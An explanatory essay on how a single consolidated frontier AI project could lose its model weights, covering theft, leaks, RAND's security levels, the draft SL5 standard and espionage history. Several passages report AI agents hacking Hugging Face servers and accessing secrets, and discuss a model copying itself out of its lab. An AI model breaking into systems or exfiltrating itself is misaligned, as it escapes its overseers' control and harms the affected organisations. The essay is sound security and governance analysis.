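# Theft or leak of a single frontier AI project's model weights

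## What would it mean for a single frontier project to lose its weights?

A trained AI model is stored as files containing its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Today several companies develop models at or near the frontier, the most capable level anyone has reached. Some writers on AI governance want to replace them with a consolidated project, a single national, international or commercial body that does all frontier development in its area of control. Their main reason is safety, since a developer with no rival close behind has time to stop and test. But the consolidated project would own the best model in existence, perhaps by a wide margin, and a spy, a criminal, a disgruntled employee or conceivably the model itself could smuggle out a copy.

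### Why nobody can recall a copied model

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it, which is the expensive step. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less per use. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behaviour, costs a small fraction of the original training. Anyone with the weights might fine-tune the model to make it better at chemistry, or to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

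Most people use a frontier model by sending requests to the developer's servers, without having access to the weights. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic banned accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, users can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can do none of these things. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

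Someone who steals weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but the stolen model may be more dangerous. A developer who plans to publish weights can test the model and prepare it first, whereas a thief may get an unfinished version with little or no safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that stolen weights would pose risks like those of open-weight models but "potentially without any of the mitigations", and that the thieves would escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to be careful.

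Unlike a stolen machine, stolen weights cannot be recovered in a way that undoes the theft. The project still has its own copy and may never learn that someone else has one too. The new holder can duplicate the weights for the price of storage, and if an investigator finds a copy and deletes it, nobody can show that it was the last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accepts this limit in a draft treaty that is otherwise very strict. The treaty would cap further training of existing models, but the paper concedes that for models with published weights it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them".

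Model weights are usually compared to nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) likens a shared AI project to a central uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under international inspection. The analogy fits the institutions better than the material. Inspectors can discover that uranium is missing by weighing it, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

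A rival that obtained a copy of the weights would have an already trained model. Stolen code and research ideas would also be useful, but the rival would still need chips, money and months to train a model of its own.

### Four kinds of loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because a successful theft by a competent intelligence service would also leave no confirmed public record.

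If a state secretly steals the weights, there is one new holder. Several laboratories and agencies inside that state may use the copy, but the government has good reason to keep it from everyone else, because each additional holder reduces its advantage. The state probably has the chips and engineers to start using the model immediately. This kind of loss is the hardest for the project to notice and leaves the fewest copies in the world.

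A criminal group is also a single holder on the first day, but its incentives are nearly opposite. It wants money and may lack the hardware to run a frontier model at scale. It can sell copies, and each sale adds a holder whom the project cannot identify. It can also demand a ransom, but paying would get the project only a promise that the group will delete the weights.

In a public leak, an insider posts the weights on purpose or someone exposes them by mistake. Anyone who downloads the files before the site takes them down, which could be a handful of people or many thousands, then has a copy and can post it again. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) lists accidental leaks of powerful models as a danger separate from deliberate acquisition by malicious actors. The distinction is sound, because defences against spies do not necessarily prevent an administrator's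 mistake.

A model could also copy itself out. At first, no new person would hold the weights. The copy would run on machines whose owner might not know it was there, and it could start further copies. No public evidence establishes that a frontier model has done this, though AI agents have broken into computers without permission. In 2026, OpenAI's agents executed code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

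These starting counts are floors. A second state can steal from the first, and a criminal can sell to a government.

### Who would run the single project

People who favour consolidation disagree about who should own the resulting project. The national version is often called a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Belfield thinks full nationalisation of the American companies is very unlikely, because buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would cause a legal and political fight.

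Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the US government, allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and the leading companies. The partners would commit in advance to buying a coming generation of AI chips, build a cluster with them and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would repeat it at larger scale and then bring in the remaining private and national projects. Private frontier training would stay legal, but the partnership would get the most advanced chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them, which would take frontier development in its area "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage and theft from including an adversary unacceptable.

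Hausenloy and his co-authors go further with MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Signatory states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else through cloud-computing providers and, later, through controls on chips. The suggested limit is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. The facility would be isolated from the internet, with compartmentalised staff and specialised encrypted hardware. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same body as the world's only project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive work. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025, many with published weights, so if MAGIC were founded now, a good deal of capable AI would already exist outside it.

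The third form is a commercial monopoly. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one in detail. "AGI Corp" would be a publicly traded company, probably American, with shareholders from around the world, including rival governments. The host state could hold competitors back by restricting their access to chips, and could waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those competitors. Bostrom leaves open whether one company is better than several.

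The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sometimes appears alongside these plans, but it would not create a frontier project. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, possibly for decades. A "globally-monitored AI development project" comes up only as one of several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Under the treaty as drafted, the theft of a uniquely advanced model would become an issue only if such a project later started work.

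The proposals also differ in how many places would hold the weights. MAGIC's default is a single site, though its proponents say a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be more practical, with some loss of security and control. Under Belfield's proposal, either users everywhere would reach the model through central servers, or the partnership would transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each member country, which could fine-tune them but would have to accept monitoring against copying. Bostrom suggests that AGI Corp spread its data centres, and possibly the weights, over several countries so that no government can seize the whole company. That would protect shareholders but give thieves more sites to target.

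Keeping the weights at a small number of sites also makes inference easier to monitor, which matters because one unmonitored copy is enough to defeat the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring inference means monitoring every running instance of a model, and for that reason proposes keeping the weights in a few data centres under very strong security.

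### Critical attempts

A critical attempt is a deployment of AI so powerful that, if it goes wrong, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build better afterwards. Scher and colleagues expect this to stop working at advanced capability levels, where humanity "would be unable to recover from failures". Not everyone shares that expectation, but the case for consolidation depends heavily on it.

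If such attempts are dangerous, it helps to have fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one-in-ten chance of ending in irreversible disaster. Five attempts would then carry about a 41% risk of at least one disaster if they fail independently, though copies of the same model may well not. Consolidation is meant to keep the number of attempts low and to leave more time before each one. Bostrom argues that a leading developer may need to pause at some critical level while its researchers build and test safeguards, and that it has less time to do so when a less cautious competitor is close behind.

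Losing the weights damages both aims. Each new holder can make its own attempts without the project's precautions, and the project itself may hurry once it knows or suspects that others have the weights. The loss also gets around the usual enforcement. Most plans for consolidation rely on policing training, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are comparatively easy to find, but someone with stolen weights doesn't need to train anything. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments must control inference as well, which they expect to be more invasive.

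How much a theft would undo depends on how well consolidation would have worked. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought doubts that merging Western developers would reduce the danger of AI takeover by much, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could curb much of the harmful racing between Western companies anyway. A project confined to the West would never have reduced the number of independent attempts to one, so a theft would undo less than it would under a working worldwide monopoly.

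### What the risk is made of

The expected harm from losing the weights has four parts: the chance of a loss, the capability gap between the stolen model and the best one its new holders had before, the number of holders able to use it, and the harm that each may do. As a rough formula:

$$E[H] = \sum_{k} P_k \, N_k \, h_k(G)$$

Here $k$ runs over the four kinds of loss, $P_k$ is the chance of kind $k$ over some period, $N_k$ is the number of holders who can run the model, and $h_k(G)$ is the average extra harm per holder, given a capability gap $G$, beyond what the same people could have done with the models they already had.

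Whether secret theft or a public leak is the larger worry depends on how likely each is, how many actors able to use the weights would get them, and how much harm each actor could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a state secretly stealing the weights, which would add one able holder, and a 2% chance of a public leak, which would add fifty. The expected number of new holders is then 0.2 from the theft and 1.0 from the leak. Although the leak is ten times less likely, it is the larger worry unless the state could do more than five times as much harm as the average downloader, which is quite possible.

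The factors also affect one another. A wide gap makes each holder more dangerous and the weights more attractive to steal, so $P$ rises with $G$, even if a single project leaves attackers fewer systems to break into. A model that copies itself is awkward to fit into the formula, because $N$ must then count independently acting copies instead of people. The sum doesn't work for critical attempts, because a catastrophe that nobody survives can happen only once. The relevant quantity there is the probability that at least one attempt fails.

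A dispersed industry also faces theft, but much of its risk comes from capabilities spreading without it. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Most Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models. Stealing a leading American model today would therefore give a Chinese laboratory roughly half a year's head start on what it would probably have built anyway. That gap is small, but the capabilities are nearly certain to spread, and they reach almost everybody. If a consolidated project did hold back outside development, it would prevent this steady spread, and a theft or leak would be less certain but would give whoever obtained the weights a larger lead.

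Some of the people who gain access to models through diffusion are defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its analysts' work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. If someone secretly stole the weights of a consolidated project, the thief would have the frontier model, while the victims of the thief's attacks would have only what the project had chosen to let them use.

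## How well can model weights be protected?

The chance that a project loses its weights depends on who wants them. Defences that stop a hobbyist do little against a large intelligence service, so calling a developer secure means little without naming the attacker. The usual scale for rating security against different attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A system is at a given level if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker.

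| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples | Typical protection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on a low-priority job | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of every sensitive interaction |
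| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Intelligence agencies of the most capable states, which can mount over 100 such operations a year | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
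| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state that has made one target a national priority | Advanced isolation from other networks |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND's researchers count among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The researchers also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. Several of these have little to do with hacking, so a developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights through an employee or a supplier.

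RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and used their judgements to score how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, assuming the target is an average technology company at SL1. For example, according to the study's press release (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Success here means making useful progress towards the weights, which is easier than stealing them.

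The scores are for a single operation, but a state can try again, so a defence that would probably stop one operation can still be poor against a patient opponent. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops the first may stop the rest for the same reason.

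The experts' views converged on criminals and amateurs, but they agreed least about states, the attackers who would matter most to a consolidated project. RAND's researchers think they may have underestimated states, partly because many of the national security experts they consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Where the laboratories stand

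In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that works with the laboratories' security staff, and she presented the estimate as her own judgement because no laboratory states its level publicly. She thought a few advanced developers might have begun on SL4, while others were much further behind.

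Estimates from a year and a half later are no better. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times cited two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House's National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

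The laboratories may still have improved their security in the meantime. RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system can stop, so a developer has to keep improving to stay at the same level as attackers improve. RAND also offers the levels as rough benchmarks, and two informed people could place the same company differently. But Thiergart, Rosen and the newspaper's sources all put the leading companies well short of the security needed to stop a determined state.

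SL3 looks achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the level down into 262 controls against 31 attack vectors, designed for a developer to put in place within six to twelve months. A developer that put them all in place would have a reasonable defence against criminals and disgruntled staff, but not against even routine operations by the leading intelligence agencies.

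Anthropic's own commitments stop at about the same level. Its published standard, ASL-3, covers cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, the company said that the standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them. RAND's similarly named SL3 does include insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3. Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It withheld its caveats on six of them, so the list is hard for outsiders to judge.

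Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, for three reasons. Its computing is spreading to more providers, whose security varies. It thinks AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences mature. And theft becomes more attractive as a developer checks its customers more strictly and makes it harder to imitate the model from its answers. A consolidated project that kept its best model entirely in-house would give foreign laboratories the strongest incentive to steal it, because they would have no legitimate access to it.

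### What SL5 would require

Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top level. It assumes an opponent equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. This first draft covers only the requirements with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, which a developer cannot add quickly once the need becomes urgent.

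The whole SL5 network would have no connection to outside networks. Within it, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and running as little software as possible. Nobody could write and run code interactively in an enclave, and every program would have to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it ran there. Experiments that a model designs and runs as part of automated research would take place in confined environments on the network but outside the enclaves.

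A physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave should prevent theft even when other defences fail, because weights are far larger than a model's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill 2 terabytes. Copying them out would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second. The lower rate would still allow around 1,700 words of plain text every second. A small research staff could work within that limit, but a public service with millions of users could not. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could continue inference at SL5 at all.

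The cap could also be a problem for developers who want to train one model across several sites. Such training moves large amounts of data between sites, and under the draft any transfer above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and her co-authors concede that this may make such training infeasible. They would like to know whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to relax the rule, but they are unsure that even several encryption devices in a row would keep out a state attacker.

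Recent news about encryption strengthens that doubt. Daily Sabah reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though the NSA and other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. The agency also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to Gupta. An adversary could likewise store encrypted weights intercepted in transit and decrypt them once it was able to. The model might be obsolete by then, but it could still be dangerous.

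The buildings would follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secrets, with shielding against stray electronic signals and interlocking doors at every entrance. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. AI chips are a bigger obstacle, because the draft requires them to protect the weights even when someone has taken over the host computer or is physically attacking the hardware, and today's chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of this protection. New hardware features take years to develop, so an AI developer has to negotiate with chipmakers long before it needs those features.

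People may be the hardest part. The draft has five tiers of vetting and monitoring, which Thiergart and her co-authors call the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private company can manage. They are not sure it is strong enough, and they raise the possibility of classified contracts or new legal powers. Rosen likewise told the Financial Times that the companies would need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the US government. (Whether a government project would in fact guard the weights better is a separate question.)

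A developer's own models can also be part of the threat. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue and hacked another tech company*, 2026). Thiergart and her co-authors treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. They expect defences against states to cover much of the problem, but version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for such models.

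### What it would cost, and how long it might take

The main drawback of SL5 is slower research. Rosen expects isolated networks, tighter supply chains and restricted staff access to slow the development of models. American secret programmes normally divide information so that each person knows only a part, and Thiergart thinks the usual extreme version of this would reduce AI companies' productivity more than they could tolerate. She also considers US clearance procedures too slow for the industry, which depends heavily on foreign staff, and doubts that many leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

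Neither of them estimates the size of the slowdown. It could be modest if developers find ways to work comfortably within the restrictions, or severe if every experiment has to wait for a review. Either way, a company with a rival six months behind has a strong reason to postpone the security work. A project without close rivals could more easily accept the slowdown, if its leaders chose to use their lead to improve security.

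The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, after which a laboratory could implement it within six months of deciding to. But several of the draft's open questions are research problems with no known solution, such as how to detect text or data designed to corrupt a model. A laboratory cut off from the internet would still face this problem because it has to bring in outside data. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably about three years late.

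Even if the task force keeps to its schedule, the defences might not be ready until the models that need them already exist. The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI, according to the draft, expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

Existing data centres could add to the delay. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying them and concluded that dozens might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. They took no position on whether the United States should start a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but warned that the weaknesses of today's facilities could doom one from the start. A consolidated project that took over the companies' buildings would have the same problem.

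### The record of losses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none of the incidents made public since then is a confirmed case either. However, RAND's 2024 study counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press coverage of a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and of a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

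In the best-documented incident of 2026, intruders gained access to a model but not to its weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key worked for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed weights or customer data. The contractors could no longer use the model once Anthropic cut off the key, whereas someone with a copy of the weights could have run it without one.

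Anthropic also exposed some of its own files in 2026. Exposed documents can embarrass a company and may help competitors, but nobody can run them as a model. According to TIME, officials and data centre operators told the Harris brothers that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, but TIME doesn't report that it included weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence about public leaks, because a frontier model that anyone can download is hard to miss. A rough calculation shows how little it says about secret theft by a state. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and that one such theft in ten would become public. Hearing of no confirmed case should lower that estimate only slightly:

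$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.18$$

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but RAND's researchers note that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

Developers can also miss failures of their own making, as an incident unrelated to theft shows. Anthropic, one of the more safety-conscious developers, took eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, to notice that its filters against biological misuse were blocking nothing in the traffic from its roughly 50,000 human-feedback contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

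### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A project could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of what makes them valuable if its methods were stolen or leaked. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, such as new model designs, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who obtained two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

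Weights are large files that a developer can keep in a few places, while insights are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who has worked on them. Many insights are also small. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Capping the data that leaves an enclave doesn't stop an engineer from taking insights to a new job. Thiergart makes the same point about code, where the secret may be only a couple of lines long.

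Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five levels of security for insights, to match the five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting staff carelessness as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of anything important. The two highest levels may require isolated workplaces and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than protecting the weights would, because insights pass through ordinary daily work.

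A thief needs chips and engineers to use a stolen training method, but the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Someone who has the weights may also be able to work out some of the techniques used to create them.

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. RAND's 2024 study lists this as an AI-specific attack. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack is about 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in areas such as coding or cyber-offence. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic now shortens and rewrites some of the visible reasoning that would help an imitator, but in August 2026 it described these defences as "not yet highly robust". A project could prevent distillation by letting no outsider use the model, but this would deny the public most of the model's benefits.

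For a consolidated project, guarding the weights is a separate task from keeping a lead over everyone else. Even if strong enclaves prevented a rival from running the project's model right away, a rival with its own chips that had hired or bribed the right people could still train something similar over the following months.

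## Is one project harder or easier to steal from than several?

Forethought's note on merging Western AI developers into a single project does not reach a clear conclusion about whether this would make theft of the weights more or less likely. Its researchers think that one project's weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would also want them more. They call the note rough and say that they are not security experts.

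### What changes when developers merge

A single project has fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It could spend more on security than any one of the firms it replaced. It would probably work closely with the US government and receive its best protection. If thieves behaved the same way whether there was one project or several, the weights should be safer with one.

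But rivals would probably respond if a government pooled all its frontier development, because doing so would show how much it values the technology. They may put more people and money into stealing it, and they may start earlier. An earlier start would hurt a new project badly, because the buildings and chips needed for the highest level of security take years to prepare.

Forethought also questions whether one project would be a smaller target. Having fewer projects means fewer security systems, but the number of employees and buildings depends on how large the projects are. In the discussion under the note, the researchers give the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and spent heavily to beat China, the new project might have 1,000 employees, any of whom could be a spy or make a mistake.

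One reader thought this was the wrong comparison because, with the same total resources, a single project probably has less to defend. Its engineers have to check one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. That seems right for a plain merger, but the researchers' example is a merger followed by rapid hiring. Whether the merged project expands depends on why a government creates it. A project meant to win a race would grow quickly, whereas one meant to slow development down might employ fewer people than the firms it replaced.

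The note makes a firmer claim about which thieves consolidation would stop. Better security makes theft harder for everyone, but it stops the least capable thieves first. China is among the most capable, and it would have a stronger motive than most because it is competing with the United States to build advanced AI. Consolidation is therefore more likely to reduce the number of actors who can steal the weights than to reduce the chance that China steals them.

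Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals have a 5% chance each year of stealing a frontier model from today's industry and China has a 20% chance. Under a single project, the criminals' chance falls to 1%, but China's stays at 20% because it tries harder. The total chance of a theft then falls only from 24% to 21%. That could still be valuable, since criminals have more reason than a state to sell copies, but it would do little for a government whose main aim was to stay ahead of China.

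If Chinese intelligence already treats American AI companies as a leading target, consolidation would add less to its efforts than the note assumes. According to The Washington Times (2026), the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of targeted state-sponsored cyberattacks on technology companies, and said the hackers were after AI capabilities China could not build fast enough on its own. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat.

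### What readers objected

A reader of Forethought's note argued that it should compare projects when their models are equally capable, rather than on the same date. A given model is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, so theft should be less likely if a single project guards it better. The single project might build that model sooner because it has more resources, but that is a separate effect.

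The researchers replied that a thief's motive depends on more than the model. If the US government pooled all resources to develop AGI as fast as possible, Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe that AGI mattered most and that the United States meant to dominate. They would then try harder to steal a model they might have pursued less urgently at a private company. The reader found this plausible but pointed out that a government could also consolidate to make AI safe, which might provoke less alarm. The researchers thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

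Another reader doubted that earlier attacks matter, because the stolen model would be weak. The researchers agreed that it would be weaker, but they were not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous. An early intrusion can also help a thief later, since a spy who joins the project in its first year may still work there when it trains a far more capable model.

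The bluntest objection was that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects mean more people who can leak or spy. One of the researchers answered that several projects don't have to be as secure as a single one, as long as each is secure enough for the risk. The researcher expected the US government to be able to provide SL4 security, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. RAND's SL4 should stop routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop their top-priority ones. A single project built to beat China might also employ more people than the separate firms would.

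That reply relies on a level of protection that no frontier developer is publicly known to have. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers, and Anthropic responded that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Protecting five projects would not cost five times as much as protecting one, because engineers only have to design a secure chip or enclave once, but each site would still need its own building, guards and vetted staff. The government could instead set strict standards for the companies to meet, and they would have an enormous financial incentive to comply. Forethought concedes that such standards might be hard to audit.

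### A worked example

One reader in Forethought's discussion put invented numbers on the comparison. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If there are three projects, the thieves have to divide their effort and have only a 33% chance against each, but their chance of robbing at least one is about 70%. In general, if each of $n$ projects independently has a chance $p$ of losing its weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss is

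$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each of five projects has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance $P$ that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. On these assumptions, merging them into a single project would make a theft more likely only if stronger attacks raised that project's yearly chance above 41%, more than four times the chance for each of the five.

However, the risk also compounds over time. A single project with a 10% chance of loss each year has a 41% chance of losing its weights within five years. The single project still does better than five firms with the same yearly risk, which would have a 93% chance of at least one loss over that period. But the firms would keep releasing new models, so a copy stolen in the first year would soon be out of date. A consolidated project that pauses to test its best model has to protect that model for as long as the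 pause lasts. To keep the risk over a five-year pause below 10%, it would need a yearly risk of about 2%.

The 41% figure also assumes that the five firms' risks are independent. But the firms may buy the same chips, rent space from the same cloud providers and run the same software, so one flaw could expose all of them. AI may link their risks further. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* describes Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks and lets hackers attack several organisations in quick succession.

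The table shows how the result changes while the average risk stays at 10% per project.

| Where the risk comes from | Chance that thieves rob at least one of five projects in a year |
|---|---|
| Each project has a separate 10% risk | 41% |
| One project has a separate 30% risk, the other four 5% each | 43% |
| About half of each project's risk comes from a cause that hits all five at once | 28% |
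| All of the risk comes from a cause that hits all five at once | 10% |

The more the firms' risks overlap, the less consolidation helps. If every theft came from a flaw that all five shared, a single project with the same 10% risk would be no safer than the group. The average number of projects robbed each year is 0.5 in every row, but shared causes make the thefts more likely to happen together. Losing five similar models to one thief is probably not much worse than losing one, so the chance of at least one loss is usually a better measure than the average.

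The second row is relevant to the objection about the weakest project. One badly protected firm raises the total by only two percentage points if thieves try equally hard everywhere, but it matters far more if they can choose their target. A thief with time for only one operation would have a 30% chance against the weak firm and a 10% chance against a consolidated project of average security. Real thieves do choose, so the objection is a good one if the weakest firm has something worth stealing.

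If one of the five firms has the best model and the others have nothing better than what a thief could already download, only the leader's 10% risk matters. Consolidation would then bring no benefit unless it improved security. The reader who invented the 50% and 33% figures called the assumption of equally capable projects a bad one, but kept it because the main argument for having several projects, that they prevent a concentration of power, also requires them to be roughly equal.

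A single project's model might also be worth more to a thief than any model in a dispersed industry. Suppose that stealing from one of five similar firms gives the thief a head start of six months, and stealing from a single project gives two years. With a 41% chance of theft each year, the five firms would give away an average of about 2.5 months a year. The single project, with a 10% chance, would give away 2.4 months. The single project is robbed about a quarter as often, but each theft gives the thief four times the head start, so the average loss is almost the same.

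### Two concentrated programmes that lost their secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, had most of the advantages a consolidated AI project would have, including a huge budget, military guards and no Western rival. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, also divided the work so that most employees knew only their own part, but Soviet intelligence still infiltrated the project.

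Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the project as part of the British delegation. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist who also worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately passed on information about the design. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of components.

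The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The spies therefore saved perhaps one and a half to three years. After the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered a description of the bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Stolen weights would be closer to a finished bomb than to a description of one, though the thief would need chips to run them.

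The case fits Forethought's prediction fairly well. Concentration and secrecy did not keep out the most capable and motivated foreign intelligence service, while historians have found no comparable success by Germany or Japan. The case also suggests a risk that Forethought's argument leaves out. Hall volunteered to spy, later explaining that he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons. A consolidated AI project would also concentrate power, and some of its researchers might decide they had a duty to break its monopoly. An employee of one company among several has less reason to think so.

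The theft also stayed hidden for years. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after the Soviet test, and Hall's role became public only in the 1990s.

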